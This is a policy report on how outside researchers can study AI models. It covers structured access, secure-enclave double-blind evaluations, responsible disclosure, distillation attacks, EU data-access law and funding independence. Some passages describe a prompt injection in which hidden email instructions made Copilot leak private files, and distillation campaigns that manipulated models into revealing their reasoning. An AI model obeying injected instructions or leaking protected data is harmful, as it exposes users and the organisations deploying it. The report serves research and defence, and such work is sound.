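Researchers can also study a model without having a copy of it, through an arrangement called structured access. They send an analysis to the company, which runs it on the model and returns only approved results. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the idea to a 2022 paper by Shevlane. Bucknall and Trager applied it to outside research in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), distinguishing between sampling a model's answers, inspecting its internals, retraining it and modifying it in other ways.

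The National Deep Inference Fabric already does something similar with open models. A company could let a researcher run the same test for political pandering on a closed model and send back only a measure of how much the activations differed between conservative and liberal users.

The company would still see the researcher's questions. If it trained its model on them, perhaps by accident, the model might do well on the safety test for that reason alone. A secure enclave can hide each side's material from the other. It is a processor that encrypts everything in its working memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so even the computer's owner can't read it.

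To run a test, one side starts an enclave, and the chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software inside. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed to use. The company then sends in its weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The fingerprint proves which program is running but not that the program is safe. If the agreed code contained a line that sent the questions to the company, the enclave would run that line. Each side therefore has to review the other's code. If part of the code is secret, the software can restrict that part to an agreed list of basic operations that can't send data out.

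*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a small trial in 2024 by the British institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. They used the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as public stand-ins for the secrets. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest on preparation and approvals.

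On 27 August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first trials with real secrets, which tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

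Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, put the loss of computing speed at under 5%, but this is Nvidia's figure and they did not measure it themselves. As in 2024, the main cost was people's time, spent on legal agreements and code review. The trial also had some important limits:

- Gemini depended on Google code that AVERI could not fully inspect. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
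- Google's own services signed and checked the proof of what was running, so the evaluators still had to trust the company from which they were hiding their questions.
- The model ran on a single H100 chip. Larger models need many chips working together, and the timing of messages between them could leak information.

The people who reported these trials also built or ran them. Both trials collected only a model's answers, so they do not show how well enclaves would work for studying activations or users' conversations.

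### Findings that help attackers

A researcher needs only black-box access to find a prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards. Someone testing a version without safeguards can learn more, such as how much the model could help a beginner make a weapon. The harm from publishing these findings depends on which details are included. A report can show the public that a safeguard is weak by stating that an attack works on 40% of attempts, without publishing the exact prompt, which would let anyone exploit the weakness.

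In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private files. They published the details after Microsoft had fixed the flaw, so attackers could no longer use them against Copilot but other companies could still learn from them. Delaying publication works less well when the company can't fix the problem, because the finding will be just as dangerous in 90 days. In that case, researchers could publish the attack's success rate and general method, and give the prompts used in it only to the company and a government institute.

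Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators agree to report dangerous abilities to the developer within a set number of hours. That is sensible if the developer can't also use the agreement to block publication. A fixed deadline, such as the 30 business days in the EU's code of practice, prevents the developer from delaying publication indefinitely.

Many findings about harms to users don't need to be delayed for security reasons. If a team found that a chatbot encouraged self-harm in a tenth of conversations with suicidal users, publishing the result would barely help attackers, and parents and doctors would want to know immediately.

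It is hard to say how often published safety research has helped attackers, because no comprehensive public system exists for reporting misuse of AI models. Criminals can build harmful tools without that research. Hurel and colleagues describe WormGPT, a tool for writing malicious software and phishing messages, whose creator retrained a model that anyone could download.

### Copying a model through its answers

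Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor with only black-box access can do it too.

There is strong evidence that companies' models are being copied on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

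Academic studies usually involve far fewer exchanges than Anthropic's case. A study of how a chatbot treats users of ten ages in five languages might collect 34,000 replies, about 0.2% as many. But a research account with high usage limits and little monitoring would be useful to a competitor. A company can reduce that risk by tying each account to a named team, setting a quota that suits the approved study, and checking that the team's questions match the study.

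Hurel and colleagues also suggest forbidding evaluators from logging a model's answers in a way that would allow distillation. Such a rule would need careful wording, because researchers have to keep the answers so that others can check their results.

Companies have tightened access for everyone. Their main concern is a model's reasoning, the notes it writes while working out an answer. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that manipulated its models into revealing this reasoning, without breaking into any database. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published twelve days later, estimates that new methods reduced the amount of data copyists obtained by 90% to 99%. These include restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards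 Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), covers a paper OpenAI published in November. Before the agencies' accusation, OpenAI had been closing thousands of accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands, with a sharp rise over the summer. It had also trained copies of one small model on either full reasoning or summaries and final answers, and the copies trained on full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests.

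That result gives OpenAI a good reason to show API customers only summaries of a model's reasoning, but the same limit applies to researchers who use the API. Someone studying whether a model hides its intentions would want the unedited reasoning, which Transluce's staff can read during their assessment at OpenAI. A company could give other researchers structured access to the unedited reasoning, letting them search and classify it on the company's computers without taking copies.

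### Trade secrets under the DSA

Commercial secrets are most likely to leak through documents, training data and conversations with staff. Hurel and colleagues rate training data as a high risk because it can show a competitor how to build a similar model. But the actual leaks they cite involve people the companies had chosen themselves. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. An Anthropic contractor left a folder open to the public that showed which websites to use in training the company's models, though there is no evidence that anyone misused it. Outside researchers may have a better record partly because so few of them have had access to confidential information.

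Article 40(5) of the DSA lets a company ask for changes to a reasoned request, but Article 40(6) requires the company to propose another way of providing the data, or other data that would serve the purpose. Suppose a vetted team asked for the classifier that OpenAI uses to detect suicidal planning. OpenAI might object that competitors could copy it. Under the European Commission's delegated act, the Digital Services Coordinator would have to consider whether OpenAI had backed up its claim, how likely and serious the harm would be, and how far the conditions of access already reduced the risk.

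OpenAI could offer to run the classifier on test conversations the team chose and return the results. The team would learn the error rates, which might be all it needed, without seeing how the classifier worked.

The coordinator can consult experts who have no ties to either side. It can also ask OpenAI for more evidence, but it must decide by the normal deadline even if OpenAI doesn't reply.

*Who gets to see inside?* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, sets out the companies' case. "Systemic risk" is a broad term, and the delegated act's examples of data are wide-ranging and not binding, so a company can't predict what it will have to hand over. Companies have also never had to disclose such data, and the safeguards are untested in practice. These are fair complaints about a new law, but they support putting careful conditions on access more than refusing it.

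Researchers reply that they have little defence when a company objects to a data request on weak grounds. Van de Kerkhof (2025) points out in *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* that if a company objects to a request for internal policies or inferred data, neither the researcher nor the Digital Services Coordinator can do much to verify the objection. Checking the company's data catalogue isn't enough, because the catalogue doesn't have to be complete.

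Even an unsuccessful objection can delay access by about four months if it goes to mediation. That is a third of a one-year grant, and van de Kerkhof warns that some researchers may receive their data only after their funding has ended.

### Applicants from rival states

The DSA does not require a research organisation to be in the EU, so a university anywhere in the world can apply for data. Van de Kerkhof worries that a government could take the data from a university it controls or puts under pressure. He mentions universities in Russia and political involvement in American ones, most recently in Florida.

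The delegated act lets a coordinator take longer over an application if sharing the data might threaten the EU's security. Van de Kerkhof notes that the act does not explain how such a threat should affect the final decision. A coordinator could perhaps rely on the condition that applicants keep data confidential, which a university can't promise if its government can demand the data.

The coordinator can also require a secure processing environment that gives each researcher a separate identity and logs their activity. This makes it much harder to copy conversations in bulk. It would not stop a researcher from looking up a dissident and remembering what they read, so the software should also prevent searches for particular people.

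American restrictions have affected allies as well as rivals. In September, the British institute lost access to unreleased models because of them. National limits are easiest to defend for weights and models without safeguards, because a hostile state could use either directly. They make much less sense for a classifier's error rates, which a vetted researcher would have to publish anyway.

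## Who counts as qualified, and can publicly supported research stay independent?

A researcher's country can count against an application. In most schemes, eligibility also depends on who employs the applicant, even though journalists, support groups and people working alone are sometimes the first to notice a harm. Funders and data providers may still influence what accepted researchers study and publish.

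### Who can apply

The table compares the EU's two rights to data under the Digital Services Act (DSA) with the Alignment Project, the British-led grant fund.

| Applicant | Article 40(4): non-public data | Article 40(12): public data | Alignment Project: grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Charity | If it does scientific research in the public interest | Yes | Yes |
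| Journalist | Only through a research organisation | Perhaps, if the work is research free of commercial interests | Only through an eligible employer |
| Independent researcher | No | Yes | Needs a host, which the fund offered to help find |
| Team in a poorer country | Yes, to study risks in the EU | Yes, to study risks in the EU | Yes, but the host must pay the costs first |

Rules that look open can still exclude researchers outside the EU. A team in Nairobi that wanted to know how often ChatGPT gives Kenyans dangerous medical advice in Kiswahili could use Article 40 only if the answer would help explain a risk in the EU. Data protection law is another obstacle, because letting someone in Kenya view Europeans' personal data counts as sending the data abroad. That requires special contracts or other safeguards unless the EU has recognised the country's privacy law as adequate.

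Applying also costs small teams proportionally more, because much of the work is the same whatever the project's size. If an application for data took lawyers and security staff 40 days at £500 a day, the £20,000 cost would be about 4% of an average Alignment Project grant but 40% of the smallest one. A large university may already employ these people, while a charity with six staff would have to hire them.

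Companies can restrict even the researchers they accept into their own schemes. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which four chosen laboratories receive Meta's data on teenage users but may not ask what content those teenagers saw or shared. The laboratories therefore can't check Meta's internal finding that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of the feeds of teenagers with body image problems, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers.

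### How strict should vetting be?

Regulators care about an applicant's employer because it gives them someone to hold responsible. A university can sign a contract, discipline a researcher who leaks a conversation, and pay compensation. Goanta and Iamnitchi, whose team failed to get TikTok's data, now see an Article 40 application as the university's, with a researcher representing it publicly. When several universities apply together, they need contracts that settle whose security standards apply and who is liable for a leak. Goanta and Iamnitchi also point out that a poorly prepared application wastes the time of the Irish regulator, which handles most of the requests.

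A university post is weak evidence that someone will handle data properly. The psychologist whose app supplied Cambridge Analytica with Facebook users' data worked at Cambridge University. A secure computer system that logs what each researcher does protects users better than a university affiliation requirement, and it works equally well for professors and freelance reporters.

Strict vetting can also keep out people who are good at finding harms. In October 2016, reporters at ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, bought a Facebook advertisement aimed at house hunters. They set it to exclude users Facebook had linked to Black, Hispanic or Asian American people, and Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. US law forbids racial discrimination in housing advertisements, and in 2019 the federal housing department charged Facebook with breaking that law.

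ProPublica found this problem without confidential data, but finding out how many advertisers had done the same would have required Facebook's records. Access rules could therefore depend on how sensitive the data are. A company could give a classifier's error rates to anyone who asked. Access to full conversations is a good reason to require an institution that can be held responsible for a leak, but a charity or freelance researcher could meet that condition through a host institution. The DSA's coordinators could help them find one. A secure computing environment run by a public body would also save small teams much of the cost of building their own.

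### Does company money change research?

The most thorough evidence comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with independent ones. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37).

The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of research quality, and they were better at concealing who had received which treatment. The bias therefore probably came from decisions those checks don't cover, such as which rival drug to test against or which results to publish. A regulator who checked only whether a company's study was competent could easily miss the bias.

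Research on social media is closer to research on AI. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them, or published with their staff. It found such ties in 49% of the articles, but only 20% of the 295 disclosed any. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties.

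The team defined a tie broadly, so one recent paper written with a Google employee counted even if the new article was about another company's product. But the team also missed many ties. When it checked journal editors' CVs, it found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which companies had funded the editors.

Company ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms work, which is more likely to find fault with the product. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether companies changed what researchers studied or supported people who already preferred those subjects. In the second case, too little of the published research would examine the product, even if every researcher were honest. In a University of Sydney (2018) review of corporate influence on research agendas in other industries, 19 of 36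 articles showed a comparable pattern, with companies favouring work on things they could sell.

Standards of proof can also vary. In their 2025 essay, Bak-Coleman and colleagues contrast two studies of Facebook. A company study of Facebook's benefits for well-being used a lenient threshold, p < 0.1, which chance alone would meet up to one time in ten. In the 2020 election study, people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump, with p = 0.015. The researchers then corrected for having tested many outcomes, which raised the p-value to 0.076, and they did not count the result as significant. The correction was good practice, but the corrected result would still have met the company's threshold. Someone who read both papers might conclude that Facebook improves well-being and has no effect on votes, partly because the papers used different standards.

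### Public programmes with company sponsors

There is no public evidence that any of the four companies helping to fund the Alignment Project influenced a grant. OpenAI and Microsoft are very unlikely to have shaped the first call for proposals, because the UK government announced the 60 winners on the same day it announced that the two companies were joining.

Companies are more likely to affect which subjects get funded. An AI company can comfortably support mathematics that may help keep future models under control, but it has less reason to pay for a study of how many people its current chatbot has harmed. Alignment research needs the money, but if companies contribute only to funds whose subjects suit them, research on harms to users will fall behind even if no sponsor interferes with a funding decision.

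The fund's advisers also have ties to companies. The government's announcement lists seven advisers, including Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind. It describes Zico Kolter only as a Carnegie Mellon professor, although he joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A fund for alignment needs advisers who know the leading models well, and most such people have connections to the companies. A public register of each adviser's interests and the decisions they stay out of would solve most of the problem.

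### CAISSI and the White House

Governments can put pressure on research more directly than companies can, particularly when the researchers are their own staff. On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the Trump administration had asked officials at CAISSI, the American centre that tests AI models, to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two anonymous former government officials. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

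Critics quoted in the story feared the White House might change or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It needs both, as its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. It also had no permanent director. The government hired and fired one within days in April, and the next resigned a few months later.

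Two anonymous sources are weak evidence on their own, but an earlier report supports them. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an account in The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the same account, the commerce secretary had six months earlier invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre.

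The centre has also stopped publishing its research, which affects outside researchers more than who its staff report to. In a letter dated 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, responded to press reports that the centre had been ordered to stop, and asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let it publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supports the administration's work on securing American systems, but he argued that the centre's published tests had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

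When a centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell which results it withheld for security and which would only have embarrassed someone.

### The cancelled science grants

In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began cancelling grants that did not fit its new priorities. Its *Updates on Priorities* (2025) lists diversity, environmental justice and misinformation among the affected subjects. It says the NSF will not support research on combating misinformation if the work "could be used to infringe" Americans' free speech. Researchers could not appeal the cancellations within the NSF.

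By 21 May the foundation had cancelled 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*. COSSA, an association of social science organisations, took these totals from the foundation's list. Nearly half the grants were for science education.

A much smaller number concerned misinformation. Bainbridge (2025), in *Misinformation Research at the National Science Foundation*, searched the foundation's grant summaries and found 68 cancelled grants that mentioned misinformation or disinformation:

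68 / 1,752 ≈ 4%

This count of grants on the subject is approximate, because some summaries may mention misinformation only in passing and a project on conspiracy theories might never use the word.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the cancelled grants that concerned AI. Grant Witness' *NSF Summary*, from an independent group that tracks the cancellations, lists 85 in computer science, worth $44.6 million, but many computer science projects have nothing to do with AI, and some AI projects belong to other departments. The group's figures also cover only 1,043 grants in total. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) reports that one round included research on deepfakes, so some of the cancelled work did involve AI.

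Bainbridge notes that the government's next budget request planned no cut to the foundation's AI research apart from excluding work on misinformation. Researchers could still seek money to make a chatbot more capable, but those studying how its false claims spread before an election had reason to worry.

The researchers who got their grants back did so through the courts. In June 2025 a federal judge ordered the foundation to restore certain grants to University of California researchers. The foundation reinstated 114 but kept the original end dates, so teams that had lost two months had to ask for extra time.

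### The Dickey Amendment

Political pressure can have lasting effects on research, as it did on American firearm research. In 1993 a study funded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, linked keeping a gun at home to a higher risk of being killed there. Gun rights groups accused the agency of campaigning against guns. In 1996 Congress passed the Dickey Amendment, which barred the CDC from spending injury prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". Congress also took $2.6 million from the part of the CDC's budget that had paid for firearm research, the amount the agency had spent on that research the year before.

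The amendment did not forbid research, but officials could not be sure which findings someone would call advocacy, and they had just seen what they could lose over an unpopular study. By the early 2010s the CDC was spending only about $100,000 a year on the subject. Some researchers moved to other fields. Garen Wintemute, an emergency doctor at the University of California, Davis, kept his work going with more than $1 million of his own money, and in 2016 California agreed to pay for a research centre there.

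Congress made clear in 2018 that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence, but large-scale federal funding returned only with the 2020 budget, which gave the CDC and the National Institutes of Health a combined $25 million. The NSF's wording on misinformation is similarly vague. A study that counts a chatbot's false claims about vaccines does not limit anyone's speech, but a cautious official might still reject it.

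### The air-pollution reanalysis

The Health Effects Institute in Boston shows that research can survive pressure from both government and industry. It began studying the effects of vehicle emissions in 1980, and it gets about half of its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and half from the motor industry.

Its hardest test concerned the Harvard Six Cities Study, which found in 1993 that the death rate in the most polluted of six American cities was 26% higher than in the cleanest, after allowing for smoking and other differences. The EPA relied on this study and a larger one using American Cancer Society data when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the original records, but the Harvard researchers had promised to keep the health data of 8,111 people confidential. Critics attacked the work as "secret science"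 (Harvard Magazine, 2018).

The owners of both datasets agreed to let an outside team examine them under the Health Effects Institute's supervision. According to the institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study*, the team, led by Daniel Krewski, first checked a sample of the original data and tried to reproduce the published results. It then tested whether the results held up under other statistical models. The team found a programming error in the Six Cities data that had left out 14 deaths and about 1% of the follow-up time, but correcting it changed the results little. The team's report, published in July 2000, confirmed the link between pollution and death in both studies.

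The arrangement worked for several reasons. The sponsors had opposing interests, so a result that pleased one was unlikely to please the other, and neither could choose the projects or edit the reports. The institute had one group of scientists select and oversee research and another review it, and it had committed to publishing results whichever side they favoured. Krewski's team could see the confidential records without releasing them, which protected participants' privacy and gave critics an independent check.

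The political argument continued after the reanalysis, and in 2018 the EPA proposed limiting its own use of studies whose data were not public. But nobody could still fairly claim that outsiders had never checked the Six Cities data.

An AI version of the institute would face a problem that this one did not, because AI companies hold the relevant records and often want to keep them closed. In the air-pollution dispute, university researchers held the disputed records and the industry wanted them opened. A jointly funded institute could check OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning only if OpenAI agreed to provide the data or a law required it to.

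### Which programmes have safeguards?

Both American cases support mixed funding. Congress could nearly end federal firearm research because so much of it depended on one agency, while the Health Effects Institute had two main sponsors. But sponsors also need to stay out of the choice of projects, as they did at the Institute, because mixed funding alone is not enough. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Part of that gap may be because public bodies support different kinds of trial, and 80% is still high.

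Published award criteria make it harder for an official to reject a project because its likely findings are unwelcome. But these criteria did not protect the researchers the NSF funded, because the foundation changed its priorities after awarding the grants. Researchers therefore also need a right to finish work that meets the original terms, or at least an independent appeal.

The grant agreement should include a right to publish, so that this is settled before anyone knows the results. A sponsor may still need to review a draft, for example to remove personal data or a working attack method. The agreement can limit that review to a short list of reasons, as Anthropic's terms for METR do, and to a fixed period, as the EU's code of practice normally does.

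| Arrangement | Money and choice of projects | Published criteria | Right to publish | Limits on prior review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Mixed funding, but sponsors could score proposals | Yes | Funders may set restrictions case by case | None in the published rules |
| NSF grants | Public money; the foundation can cancel awards | Yes | Normally | The foundation does not normally approve papers |
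| DSA Article 40(4) | No funding; researchers choose the project | Yes, in law | Yes, and a duty to do so | The company has no veto over findings |
| EU code of practice | No public funding; companies choose evaluators | Each company writes its own | Yes, under the code's conditions | Normally 30 business days |

None of these arrangements has all four safeguards. The Alignment Project could add the missing ones without a new law. Its next grant agreements could guarantee publication, list the few things a funder may ask a team to remove, and give the funder 30 days to ask. Its company sponsors could pay into a shared fund and leave the scoring to people who work for none of them.
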